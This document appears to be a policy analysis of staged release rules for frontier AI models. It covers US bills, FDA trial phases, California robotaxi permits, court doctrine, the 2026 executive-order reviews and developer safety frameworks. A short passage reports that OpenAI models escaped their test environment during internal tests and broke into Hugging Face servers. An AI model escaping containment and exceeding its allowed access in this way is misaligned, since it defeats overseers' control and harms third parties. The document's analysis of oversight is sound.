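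The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. The government would write safety standards that models must meet, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that already tests advanced models, could require companies to set and keep to limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities". In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

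| Decision | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each stage permits | Congress: no release before approval | Developer | Congress: testing before internal and before external use |
| Trigger | Regulator, relying on outside tests | Developer, in its safety framework | Government, in its safety standards |
| Threshold | Regulator, when it approves or refuses | Developer; government only when it blocks a model | Government, in its safety standards |
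| Measurement | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Revision | Regulator | Developer, subject to the verifier | Government |

The last row is an inference from the structure of each bill, since whoever writes a standard can normally rewrite it. None of the three bills would put a test score in the statute. The state laws don't contain one either, and they leave capability thresholds to developers' own safety frameworks.

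SAFE draws the most useful line of the three for staging because it counts internal use as a stage. A rule that starts at release would miss a developer that runs a powerful model only for its own engineers. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would wait 18 months, while emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. During that period, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no standard for approving one. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would use about 11 times as much compute by the end of those 18 months (5^1.5 ≈ 11).

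Some bills would delegate less, and others far more. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal testing programme whose stated purposes are mainly to give Congress the data it needs for oversight, leaving later choices to legislators. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Ban Superintelligence Act would let the secretary of a new AI department define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as the technology changes. The worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison.

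### Drug trials

Regulators already run compulsory stages in other industries. The best known is the sequence of trials for new medicines in the United States, which arose from a failure to limit early access to a drug. In 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held the application back because it lacked safety data. Meanwhile the company gave samples to more than 1,000 doctors as "investigational" supplies, and nearly 20,000 Americans took them. No rule limited how many patients could receive a drug at this early stage. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe.

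Congress responded in 1962 by requiring substantial evidence that a drug works, as well as evidence of safety, before it could be sold. The FDA, not Congress, set the trial phases, in regulations issued the following year. The current version describes Phase 1 as generally involving 20 to 80 people, mainly to study safety and dosage, Phase 2 as usually involving no more than several hundred patients, and Phase 3 as involving several hundred to several thousand.

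Only the last step in this process, sale to the public, needs the FDA's explicit approval. A company that wants to start human trials files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. The agency can also halt a trial later. It normally discusses the evidence with the company at the end of Phase 2, but the company doesn't need a licence to enter Phase 3. A slow FDA review therefore delays public sales but not small trials. A release law could copy this by letting developers share a model with selected partners unless the regulator objected, and requiring explicit approval to release open weights.

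Roughly 8 per cent of drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 reached the market, based on success rates published by the industry group BIO. About 52 per cent of drugs entering Phase 1 moved on to Phase 2, 29 per cent of those moved on to Phase 3, 58 per cent of those reached an application for approval, and 91 per cent of applications succeeded. The successful drugs took about ten and a half years, and a patent protects the company's income for part of that time. A frontier model has no such protection, and competitors overtake it within months, so stages of that length would amount to a ban.

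Phase 3 still misses things, and a little arithmetic explains why. If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5 per cent and solving for a small p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of some harm can only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, rates above about 1 in 1,000. A drug's harms can therefore go undetected until after it is approved. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. This harm was especially hard to spot because many patients have heart attacks and strokes anyway.

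The same formula shows the limits of what a stage of AI access can establish. If a developer gives a model to 500 partners and sees no misuse, the rate of misuse among such users could still be 0.6 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 users. Even that assumes the developer would notice every case and that the partners resemble the public, when chosen partners are surely better behaved. An early stage with no observed problems is decent evidence about accidents, but it is poor evidence about malicious use, which has to be tested for deliberately.

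In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA changed its own stages by creating accelerated approval by rule. A drug for a serious illness could go on sale based on a substitute measure, such as a change in blood cell counts, if the company then ran trials to confirm the benefit. Congress wrote the arrangement into statute in 2012, when it had twenty years of the FDA's experience to judge, and tightened it in 2022 after many confirmatory trials ran late.

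### Driverless cars in California

California's permits for driverless vehicles are a closer match, because the product is software and a company can change it overnight. A 2012 statute allowed testing on public roads and required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for testing and later public use by the start of 2015. The rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014. The rules for testing without a driver and for public use came in April 2018, more than three years late.

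The resulting system has three permit stages: testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Each permit specifies the area and conditions in which the company may operate. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses passenger services and decides separately whether a company may charge fares. A company can therefore be allowed to run self-driving cars in San Francisco but not to sell rides in them.

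Waymo received the first permit to test without a driver in October 2018. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reached paid driverless service in June 2022, at first only at night, in part of San Francisco and at no more than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour, over objections from city officials, who reported that the cars had obstructed fire crews. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

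The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, saying that the company posed an unreasonable risk to the public and had misrepresented the safety of its technology. According to the DMV, Cruise had not at first shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other parts of the state.

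The suspension worked quickly because Cruise still controlled every car, as a developer controls a model on its own servers. The evidence and triggers were weaker. Both agencies relied heavily on what the companies told them, and the 2018 rules set no minimum number of miles that a company had to drive before applying for the next permit. In April 2025, seven years later and after a serious injury, the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The first version of a release rule might likewise have to rely on the regulator's judgement while officials collect the data needed to choose a number.

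### How far courts let an agency go

The FDA and the DMV both act under statutes that clearly authorise what they do. US courts have grown less willing to let agencies act without such a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly authorised it. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorisation when it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Compulsory stages for the most valuable products of the largest US companies would very likely count as such a power. An agency couldn't base them on an old consumer protection or emergency supply law, so Congress has to state in the act that the regulator may delay or forbid a release.

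Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Under the earlier *Chevron* rule, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If an act restricted the "public release" of a model, and an agency treated sending the weights to 200 companies as public release, a court would now choose the best reading of the term itself. Different courts might choose differently until the Supreme Court settled the matter.

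The decision still allows Congress to give an agency discretion, for example to define a term or set a level. Courts then check that the agency stayed within that grant and reasoned properly. So "a model above the capability threshold that the Secretary sets by rule" is much safer wording than "a dangerous model". The same applies to words such as "stage" and "partner". Congress can define them itself or state that the agency will, but if it does neither, judges will now decide what they mean.

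The Constitution gives Congress the legislative power, so since 1928 the Supreme Court has required any delegation to an agency to contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Opponents of agency power hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would make this requirement stricter. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service using charges that the regulator sets. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the statute described whom the fund should serve and limited the charges to what was sufficient for that purpose.

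If Congress need not put a number on a charge worth billions of dollars a year, it probably need not put one on a test score, so long as it states the aim. An instruction to "set the level at which a model would materially help a novice cause mass casualties" would give a court a standard for reviewing the agency's decision. The Ban Superintelligence Act looks more vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge, because the secretary would define its central term and violations would carry criminal penalties. The Supreme Court has accepted criminal liability based on an agency decision before, when it upheld the attorney general's power to ban new drugs temporarily in *Touby v. United States* (1991), but that statute required a finding of imminent hazard to public safety and listed the factors to weigh.

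*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that, under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the under secretary in charge, without the Senate confirmation that all other under secretaries of commerce need. It attributes this to a drafting quirk. The Constitution permits such appointments only for officials whose decisions a superior can overrule, so a politician must stay in charge of the thresholds for the arrangement to be lawful, which some of the bill's supporters may not want.

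The EU treaty requires the essential elements of a subject to be set in legislation. The Court of Justice explained in 2012, when it annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, that provisions requiring political choices between conflicting interests are essential. The Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 compute threshold because the legislature chose the aim and listed the factors to consider. It couldn't use the same power to make developers of large models wait six months before publishing weights. That rule would require weighing public safety against the freedom to do business and share research, and the AI Act doesn't settle that balance. The Commission would have to propose an amendment to the act.

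### Staff, money and delay

The usual objection to having agencies set the stages is that they don't know enough. The best AI researchers work for the companies, partly because most US federal staff can earn no more than about $200,000 a year, far less than frontier laboratories offer. Schuett and colleagues doubted in 2024 that officials could write detailed safety rules.

The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any of them. If CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. The July FRONTIER bill carried a similar risk, because the new under secretary would have had to complete three rules, each with notice and comment, within 180 days.

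More money could solve some of this. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 34 new models passing 10^26 in 2028. Five full runs of ARC-AGI-3 would have cost $1.2 million for GPT-6 Astra. If a thorough test of each new model cost the same, testing all 34 once would cost about $41 million. Testing them twice would leave under $20 million of that year's budget for everything else. Computing is the largest part of the testing cost, and the law could require developers to provide it. Even if the money were authorised, Congress would still have to appropriate it separately each year.

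Another established way to fund a regulator is to charge the companies it oversees. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Critics argue that an agency dependent on fees may become too friendly towards the companies that pay them. Congress can reduce this risk by fixing the fee in advance and charging it whether or not the regulator approves the model.

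Congress can also lift the limit on officials' pay, as it did for the banking regulators in 1989, and place government evaluators inside AI companies, as SAFE proposes. The evaluators would see training runs and failed experiments that companies would leave out of written submissions. They would also work every day with people whose company they might want to join. A ban on taking a job there for a year or two afterwards would reduce this conflict of interest, though it would make recruitment harder.

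The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) takes a different view, describing private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They may well be, but the government would still need expertise. The Commerce Department would have to decide which verifiers deserve a licence, and it would need people who can tell a rigorous test from a lenient one.

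The objection is strongest against an agency that has to choose tasks, harnesses and cutoffs for every kind of harm from scratch. It is weaker against one that weighs evidence put forward by others, as drug reviewers mostly do. The harm from a staff shortage also depends on what the law prescribes when the regulator is late. Under the framework that the institute criticised, a model is approved by default, so an overworked agency lets dangerous models through. A strict approval regime like MONITOR's would imply that the model stays blocked, which delays harmless models, and companies will press Congress to fund the agency properly. Approval by default is tolerable for a hosted release to a few hundred partners, since the developer can withdraw access the day the evaluators find a problem, but developers should not publish weights until the regulator has answered.

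## Release stages set case by case: US government review in 2026

Between April and July 2026, while Congress was still drafting its bills, US officials influenced who could use four frontier models and when, though no statute defined the stages. These cases are direct evidence about staged release, unlike the coverage thresholds in state and EU law, because officials decided who got access and when it widened.

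### Mythos Preview and its 50 users

A developer set the first limits. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company had given the model to 50 organisations, which, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, were using it to find and patch flaws in their software. Anthropic said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly to watch for misuse. Anthropic had the narrower aim of letting defenders repair their systems before attackers had an equally strong tool.

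Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations, and the White House opposed the plan. Officials cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The concern about computing power was unrelated to how dangerous the model was. As a customer, the government benefits when the model has fewer users, and no rule stopped officials from considering that benefit. It was also unclear whether the White House could lawfully block the expansion, and Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the White House's authority to do so.

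Mythos changed the administration's policy. In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director discussed the model in meetings with technology companies and trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

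An executive order was nearly ready by late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it. The May draft set a first stage of up to 90 days, during which the government would have a model before other partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts. Nobody published an estimate of how long the testing would take, so the 30-day limit, like the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, looks like the product of bargaining.

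### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and fixing the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

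- a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- if it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- the developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order gives access to the government first, then to selected partners and, by implication, then to everyone else. The 30 days come before release to partners, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage and names no finding that would end it. Under the text, a developer could release a model to the public the day after releasing it to partners, or officials could press the developer to wait for months.

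The trigger is also narrow, since only hacking ability counts. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This suited the problem that Mythos had raised, because a 30-day head start reduces the danger by allowing time to patch software flaws. The same notice does much less against a biological threat.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't tell on its own whether a model will cross it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that the public won't be able to comment on the criteria, whereas it could if a civilian agency wrote them into a rule. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, since taking part would mean giving a model to a US intelligence agency. A company can ask about a model before finishing it, which gives earlier warning than a test just before release.

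Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing a model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, write that companies that stay out of the voluntary scheme may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources and being chosen as an early partner for other companies' models. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with wide participation would tend to become the standard by which others judge a company's conduct.

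### Ninety minutes in June

In June Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with additional guardrails, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the company a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and it suspended access to both models worldwide. The most detailed public account is one party's version, the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit for government records. The complaint says the directive rested on an export-control power that the government had never before used to control access to an AI model.

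The restriction barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to EFF, a digital civil liberties group. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. A company running a public service seldom knows its users' citizenship and could hardly have checked it for all of them in ninety minutes, so the restriction worked in practice as a recall.

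The Commerce Department then reopened access in steps. It first let a limited set of "trusted partners" designated by government agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on both models on 30 June. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security in the meantime. The government has not published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

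The June order said it created no licensing requirement, but this did not protect Anthropic. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Two models went offline on 12 June even though the order had created no licence. A release law therefore has to state whether its stages replace the government's other ways of restricting a model or add to them. Otherwise a developer could pass every stage and still lose its users within hours.

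The choice of export controls also explains the speed. The main US export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts officials' actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirements and most of its provisions for court review. An ordinary significant rule could take eight months to go through two White House reviews, the shortest comment period and the final wait before it takes effect, not counting drafting time. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 began and ended within 18 days. That speed would have been valuable if officials had found something seriously wrong with the models, but only because Anthropic still hosted both.

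EFF saw the export controls as an escalation of a feud between the government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier sanctioned Anthropic after the company publicly refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF called those sanctions, which a court had temporarily blocked, retaliation. Some evidence weighs against EFF's view, since the export controls ended in under three weeks and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, soon accepted limits too. But because the government has not published its reasons, outsiders can't rule out EFF's explanation. A regulator that had to state the test result behind a restriction could easily answer such a charge.

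### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose first release OpenAI limited to about 20 partners in late June at the government's request. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The restrictions ended around 8 July, and the model went on general release on 9 July. An official said OpenAI had not needed the government's permission.

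That statement was true of the order, which disclaims any power to require permission, but it is less convincing as a description of OpenAI's position. The company had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market, and the competitor had no obvious way to appeal. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the voluntary programme was really soft compliance, because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

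| Model | First users | Who set the limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 50 organisations | Anthropic; the White House opposed adding 70 | Public version with more guardrails in June |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | The public, until 12 June | Commerce Department, through export controls | Trusted partners first for Mythos 5; all controls lifted on 30 June |
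| GPT-5.6, late June | About 20 partners | OpenAI at the government's request, with officials approving each customer | General release on 9 July |

Approving customers individually is practical for 20 of them but not for 20,000, so this kind of control can only govern the earliest stage. A stage that small also can't reveal much about misuse. Even if none of the 20 partners misused the model, the calculation used in drug trials would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a misuse rate above about 14 per cent. The fortnight could have given officials time to test the model and partners time to patch their systems, but no one outside the process knows which of these the government wanted, or what result led it to end the restrictions.

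The three cases set little precedent. Someone planning a release in mid-July could infer that the government cared about hacking ability and tended to lift its limits after two or three weeks. They couldn't tell whether officials would act before or after the release, whether the partner list would have 20 names or 50, or whether the limit would be a request or a legal order. Customers were worse off, because a business that had built a product on Fable 5 got no warning.

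### The framework completed in August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), and the next day staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only participating companies would receive the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the order did not require publication, and that the text was expected to cover the confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property terms on which the government gets a model before release. It remained unclear who could become a trusted partner and whether allied governments were eligible.

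After the meeting, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that models with open weights are exempt, and two attendees told Yicai that the president's advisers had said they would not seek voluntary tests of such models for now. The evidence is second-hand. A practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme would have no hold over Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models. But the exemption leaves out the release of weights, the one stage that nobody can reverse. A US company that withholds its weights would be asked to wait up to 30 days before giving even its partners access, while a company that published an equally capable model for anyone to download would not be asked to wait.

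The review also starts late, at most 30 days before partners get access. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during internal tests and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. No release was involved, so the review might have come too late to prevent this. The SAFE AI Act draft, which counts internal use as a stage, would at least require testing at the right time.

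The administration has given reasons for reviewing models but few for hiding the procedure. The order says that advanced AI strengthens the country but creates security problems that agencies have to handle together. It presents cooperation with industry as a way to do this without "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gives the protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI as reasons. When asked about the framework's contents on 3 August, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

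Critics mostly accept that the tests themselves should stay secret, and the dispute is over the procedure. Protect Democracy requested records from four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its request explicitly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It sought the framework's text, the list of participants, the terms they agreed to, and the process and criteria for granting access. The government's case for withholding these is weak, because none of them would help anyone cheat on a hacking test.

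Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the president on 9 September asking for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. They conceded that some passages might have to stay confidential. They argued mainly that because the framework lets the government restrict the public's access to a technology, the public should know how it uses that power. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed the text to write a law.

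The argument about competition has some support. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the discussions, though Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Stan (2026) made the competition argument in the title of her article, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A start-up with a hosted model good enough to qualify would have to plan its release without seeing rules that its larger competitors had read. The exemption for open weights reduces this disadvantage for companies that publish their models, if they can rely on it without having seen it in writing.

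Five Democratic senators had written to the White House just before the August meeting. They asked for the criteria used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. They argued that Americans and leading AI companies needed clear, transparent rules instead of shifting, improvised directives, and they wanted the administration to work with Congress on a public federal framework.

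Secrecy also stops others from learning from the government's tests. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on it, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's silence and argues that researchers can't tell whether the official review would test for the same failure. According to Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, the administration had also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments. Schuett and colleagues wanted loose early requirements to come with close outside scrutiny, but the 2026 reviews had loose requirements and gave outsiders nothing to scrutinise.

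The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No public version or announcement of a revised version appears to have followed by early December.

### Who answers for a decision

If a statute set the release stages, a company that thought an official had applied the wrong threshold could sue. The 2026 arrangement makes this difficult. Under Section 5, the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If the government only requests a delay, there may be no decision to challenge. If it uses export controls, the 2018 act rules out most of the usual grounds for a challenge, although a company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution. A company also has a commercial reason not to sue, since the same officials will review its next model.

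Congress can't easily exercise oversight either, because it hasn't seen the terms. It was also unclear whom Congress should question. In August the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work jointly, and Yicai reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge. The NSA director, who decides which models are covered, reports through the Pentagon. A staging statute could fix this with little effort by naming one decision-maker and requiring a short published reason for each restriction that leaves out the test questions.

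Officials can create a release stage without Congress, but such arrangements can be fragile because officials can't shield participating companies from lawsuits. In July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order also called for, to collect software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. Much of the partner stage's value depends on it, since early access helps little if nobody distributes the patches. But companies share information with the clearinghouse under legal protections from a 2015 act that had already lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

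### What the companies wanted, and the accord

Few of the companies defended the existing arrangement. According to 高, OpenAI wanted Congress to set one national security standard that would replace state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested getting similar laws passed in California, New York and Illinois first and then having Congress adopt the result. Anthropic, which had faced the harshest restriction, asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal replacement was at least as strong. Google proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open weights, objected to early restrictions on models themselves and argued that open models improve competition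 and cyber defence.

These positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. A national standard would spare OpenAI from complying with several state laws, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. Anthropic's request is more surprising, but it makes sense after June. A law letting the government block a model would also have to specify when it may do so, which is more protection than Anthropic had.

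In September the companies got another voluntary arrangement. After meeting President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reflects its legal status. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

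In October the president put four officials in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force told companies to report incidents and began work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would fall around the middle of February 2027. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). This resembles Google's proposal, except that Google wanted federal supervision and the task force has no legal power to supervise anyone.

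The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published those it had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

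These deadlines are more concrete than anything else the administration has published about its dealings with the laboratories, and anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they concern how a company organises itself. None of them requires a company to release a model to selected partners first, or sets a test result that would keep the model at that stage. A company could meet all five commitments and still choose its own release stages, unless officials objected to a particular model.

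## Developers setting their own thresholds under legal duty

A law could let companies keep choosing their own release stages but require them to write down, publish and follow their thresholds. Many developers already have a safety framework to start from. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Naver. California and the EU have both attached legal duties to such frameworks. These frameworks are more direct evidence than coverage thresholds because they tie a model's abilities to the conditions of its release, although few set an order in which groups of users get access.

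### From a capability level to a release decision

A safety framework starts with a harm, such as an epidemic from a home-made pathogen, and sets a capability level, which describes the ability that would make a model a serious help in causing that harm. The developer tests each new model for this ability, usually with a margin to warn staff before the model reaches the level. If the model has reached it, or if the tests can't rule that out, the developer has to add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers, customer identity checks and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

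OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, each for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. A group of its staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

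Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run early-warning tests with an alert threshold somewhat below each of the company's "critical capability levels". If a model reaches the alert threshold, they must write a response plan, and a general release has to wait until an internal body accepts the safety case.

Anthropic similarly used to have a fixed list of safeguards for each level. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has relied more on regular Risk Reports, in which the company explains what its models can do, what could go wrong and why it thinks the remaining risk is tolerable. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of planned safety work, and in some circumstances outside reviewers examine a Risk Report.

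These levels can produce something close to release stages. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It also started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted security professionals use abilities that the company blocks for everyone else. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in the most prominent staged release of the year, but wrote in its published test report on the model that its policy had not required it to do so. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a law that bound Anthropic to its own policy would have let the company sell Mythos Preview to anyone.

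### Three definitions of biological danger

All three companies have a level for help with biological weapons, and they define it differently.

| Company | Whom the model helps | How much help reaches the level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
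| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help, in set scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 matters because a fixed baseline captures increases that accumulate over many releases. Suppose 10 per cent of novices could complete some laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25 per cent can do it with the models already on sale, and 30 per cent can do it with a new model. The new model triples the 2021 success rate but raises the rate for models on sale by only a fifth, which a company could reasonably call insignificant. If every release is compared only with the one before, ten releases that each raise the success rate by a fifth will together raise it about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2) without any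 of them reaching the threshold.

Under Google's wording, the level a model reaches depends partly on what happens outside the laboratory. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the added chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. With ten attempts a year, an added chance of 0.2 per cent and 10,000 deaths per success, a model adds 200 expected deaths a year. An analyst who assumes two attempts gets 40. Nobody knows the number of attempts, so the result depends partly on a guess made inside the company. One advantage over the other two wordings is that better vaccines or screening of DNA orders would lower the expected harm and let Google release more.

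A law that required each company to follow its own framework would not set a common stage boundary. Two equally capable models could reach the public under different conditions because their developers had chosen different baselines.

### Binding a company to its own document

California's SB 53 added *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company sets and tests its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it manages the risk from using a model internally. The act leaves the content to the company, so a developer can set its thresholds as high as it likes, though it breaks the law if it then ignores them.

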